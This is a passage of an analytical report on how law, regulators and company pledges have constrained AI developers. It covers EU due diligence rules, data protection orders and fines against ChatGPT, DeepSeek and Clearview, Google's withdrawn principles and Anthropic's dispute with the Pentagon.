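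The researchers tested the method on news headlines, since newsrooms already use language models to write them and many people read only the headline. The test case was Donald Trump's false claim, in a September 2024 debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. Five models wrote headlines for real articles about the debate, following variously worded instructions. The researchers measured whether each headline corrected the claim, to assess the right of access to information, and whether it changed the political slant of the original headline, to assess freedom of thought.

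The headlines corrected the claim outright in 53.3% of cases, corrected it by implication in 28.2% and left it uncorrected in 18.5%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 left it uncorrected least often, at 13.8%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick most often, at 24.8%. But 72.8% of Claude's uncorrected headlines mentioned ethnicity, the highest share of the five models, and Raman and colleagues worried that this widened the harm to Haitians.

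Claude still does better on totals. In 1,000 headlines, it would produce about 100 that both left the claim uncorrected and mentioned ethnicity (0.138 × 0.728 × 1,000). Llama would produce at least 129 if its share was no lower than GPT-4o's 51.9%, the lowest reported for any model.

The last stage depends heavily on judgement. Raman and colleagues rated the likelihood of harm to freedom of thought as high, although the models significantly exaggerated the original slant in only 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. Their rating also reflected more frequent references to identity, but they set no threshold for it, so another assessor could have rated the same figures as low. The keyword method they used to classify headlines agreed with human readers about 79% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

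A newsroom could use such a test to choose a model or to decide that an editor must check every headline. The test covers only what a model writes, not where its training data came from or who the developer sells the model to. Raman and colleagues warn that a company could adopt their framework for public relations without changing anything important.

### What EU law still makes compulsory

The EU's 2024 Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive made a version of due diligence compulsory for large companies, but the EU narrowed the directive before any company had to comply. Accountancy Europe (2026), a federation of accountants' bodies, and CSR in Deutschland, a German government website, describe the changes.

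| | Directive of 2024 | Since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion |
| Foreign companies covered | Over €450 million in EU turnover | Over €1.5 billion |
| Start | In stages from July 2027 | July 2029 |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Compensation for victims | EU-wide rules | National law only |

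The new law was meant to simplify companies' duties "to boost EU competitiveness", according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. This is a clearer case of competitive pressure weakening a rights rule than the delay to the AI Act, which missing technical standards at least partly excused.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are large enough to fall under the directive. The French developer Mistral has far too few employees to be covered. OpenAI and Anthropic will have to comply only if their sales in the EU exceed the directive's threshold.

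The directive is also poorly suited to the way AI causes harm. It mainly covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries, its suppliers, and the firms that distribute, transport or store its products. Google would have to look into how a contractor treats the workers it pays to label Google's training data, but not into how a police force uses Google's software. The AI Act's impact assessments should cover some such uses from December 2027.

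*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) explains that people usually cannot sue a company directly for breaching the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which affects companies mostly through other laws. It adds that customers who depend on one supplier find it harder to inspect the supplier's systems or to leave. A city in that position has little leverage to demand software that respects people's rights.

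### Orders that stopped or delayed AI products

Data protection authorities already have the power to stop a company using people's data, and they have used it against several leading AI products.

| Product | What the authority did | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Italy ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023 | Left Italy for four weeks, then returned with clearer information, an opt-out from training and an age check |
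| Bard (Google) | Ireland said in June 2023 that Google had not given it enough information | Launched in the EU in July, two months later than in most countries, with more privacy information |
| Meta's language models | Ireland objected in June 2024 to Meta's plan to train on Facebook and Instagram posts | Paused for nearly a year, then went ahead with clearer notices and an easier way to object |
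| Grok (xAI) | Ireland went to court in August 2024 to stop the use of Europeans' posts on X | X agreed to suspend the use of the disputed posts permanently |
| DeepSeek | Italy ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025 | Removed its app from Italian stores and denied that EU law applied |

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT after a data breach exposed some users' conversations and payment details. It also objected that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set conditions for ChatGPT's return to Italy. One required OpenAI to explain the training to people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data it had collected.

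OpenAI met most of the conditions within weeks. It let Europeans keep their chats out of training and ask it to erase inaccurate information about them, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. It also made some of the new information available outside Europe, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023). One national regulator had therefore improved the product for people far beyond Italy, after OpenAI went a month without Italian users.

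The changes were modest, though. According to The Next Web (2023), users passed the age check by confirming that they were over 18 or had a parent's permission, so a 12-year-old could pass it too. OpenAI also kept the models it had already trained on the disputed data.

The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) gives regulators much of the credit for such changes and doubts that companies would have made them voluntarily. The timing supports this view, though nobody can prove it. OpenAI had offered ChatGPT for four months without an adequate privacy notice and produced one within weeks of the ban.

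The Forum finds that the conditions under which Meta resumed training "bore little resemblance" to its original plan. Meta had added safeguards such as removing identifying details from the data, but it still used people's public posts unless they objected, which privacy groups disliked most. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused a German consumer organisation's request to stop it. X's promise covered posts from only about three months of 2024. The Irish regulator opened a new inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

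DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, conceded the least and, unlike OpenAI, did not redesign its service to regain access to the Italian market. Its companies told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy, which the Garante (2025) called "entirely unsatisfactory". The app was no longer in the app stores, but Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* notes that the website still worked, and Romano adds that people who had already registered could keep using the app. Global Trade Alert's *Italy* (2025) lists the block as still in force.

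The difference probably depends on what each company stood to lose. OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted European customers and had to satisfy a regulator to reach them, whereas DeepSeek had no office in the EU and said it had no wish to enter the Italian market. An order to stop can therefore change a product quickly if the company values the market, but otherwise it mostly keeps the product out, and does so imperfectly.

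### The fines that companies escaped

Fines have had less effect. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for violations that included training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and failing to report the breach. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision. The court considered only one of OpenAI's ten objections, which concerned jurisdiction. PPC Land stresses that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law.

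Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT. In February 2024, nine months before Italy's regulator fined OpenAI, the Irish regulator recognised the company's Dublin subsidiary as its European base. The court in Rome held that authority over the case passed from Italy to Ireland at that point.

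Ireland may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had a base there. Christakis and Monga (2026) warn in *Establish, Then Escape?* that nobody may now be able to punish that conduct. Other developers could also launch first and set up in Ireland once a fine looks likely. Christakis and Monga point out that DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating, could escape this way. Their reading of the consequences is convincing, but the ruling came from a single judge, and they suggest that the EU Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

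The case is not unusual. PPC Land reports that nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018 has failed in court or is still being challenged. In the same month as the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon, although it largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law.

Regulators cannot always enforce fines against foreign companies. Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-recognition database, which it sells mainly to police. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU, denies that the GDPR applies to it and has not paid. In 2023 a British tribunal cancelled a further £7.5 million fine for lack of jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025.

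A lawsuit in Illinois restrained Clearview more than European regulators had, because the company could not ignore an American court as it had ignored them. Illinois law lets people sue companies that collect their face data without consent, and in 2022 Clearview settled a case by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies in the United States. It kept its police customers, however, so the settlement did little for people who fear official surveillance.

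Regulators also continue to issue smaller fines. In July 2026 Italy fined the chatbot company Character.AI €158,000, partly because it had written its data protection impact assessment late and protected minors poorly, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. Many AI engineers earn more than that in a year, so the fine would do little to deter a company from launching before finishing its assessment.

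### Google's withdrawn promise

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons designed mainly to injure people, surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and technology whose purpose contravened human rights.

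The promise had some effect at first. Later that year Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some government certifications the contract required, so the principles may not have been decisive.

In February 2025 Google deleted the list. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership". They argued that democracies should lead AI development, guided by values that include respect for human rights, and that companies and governments sharing those values should work together on AI that supports national security. Another reason they gave was that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people.

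Google still promises human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It now decides case by case on work it once refused outright. The old list was vague in places, but an employee or journalist could point to a weapons contract and say it broke the promise. That is much harder to do with a commitment to appropriate oversight.

The deletion shows how little protection a voluntary promise offers once keeping it puts the company at a competitive disadvantage, because the company can withdraw it without anyone else's consent. It does not prove that Google later built anything it had ruled out.

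### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

Anthropic kept its promise under much greater pressure. It had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

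On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days. By then OpenAI had reached an agreement with the Pentagon that allowed its models to be used for all lawful purposes, though OpenAI said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

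The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was already illegal, and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. The second argument has some merit, since voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's management. Amodei replied that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also argued, more on grounds of safety than of rights, that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

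Two courts have ruled differently on the government's reaction. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Because the rulings concern separate designations, the California judgment did not free Anthropic from the one upheld in Washington.

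On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic also warned that the government could now punish any American company for refusing its demands.

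By 20 November, the court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the same court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the dissent and the conflict with California also give the judges reasons to rehear this one.

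Anthropic's refusal is the best evidence in this field that a company will accept a loss to keep a limit on the use of its technology. The company knew what it would probably lose, and a rival was ready to take its place. It did roughly what the Guiding Principles recommend, using its contract as leverage and losing the customer when that failed. But no law required it to do so, and its limits cover less than human rights do. Its rule against mass surveillance protects only Americans, so it does not prohibit mass surveillance of Germans or Kenyans.

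The refusal may not have protected many people either, since the Pentagon can buy models elsewhere. The government penalised a company for trying to limit surveillance, despite its own legal duty to protect people's rights, and other developers will have noticed the penalty.

### Whether anything slowed the development of more capable models

None of the orders or pledges appears to have slowed the leading laboratories. Meta released Llama 3.1, then its most capable model, the month after it stopped training on Europeans' posts, and released Llama 4 the month before it resumed. xAI released Grok 3 about six months after X agreed to suspend its use of the disputed posts. OpenAI had already released GPT-4 when Italy blocked ChatGPT over what the company told people and how it used their data. These companies also had plenty of other data.

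The dispute with the Pentagon did not hold Anthropic back much either. The company lost a customer and had to do a good deal of legal work, but it kept the chips, staff and data it needed to train the next model.

The clearest slowdown by a leading company came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Its smaller-scale research continues. In an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he gave security and alignment as the reasons and said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic did not present the delay as a way to meet its human-rights duties.

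The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7% of the six weeks. The estimate comes from a model with uncertain assumptions, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's rivals are still training models and its own researchers are still finding better methods. Gan drew a similar warning about acting alone from a model of three laboratories.

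Data protection law could set a laboratory back by far more than six weeks if a regulator ordered it to erase a model. In an opinion of December 2024, the EU's data protection authorities accepted that a regulator could do this when a company had developed the model with unlawfully processed data and lesser measures would not be enough. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission had already made the photo app Everalbum delete its face-recognition algorithms in 2021. No European authority appears to have ordered the deletion of a leading language model. After the judgment in Rome, a regulator that tried would first have to show that it still had jurisdiction over the case.
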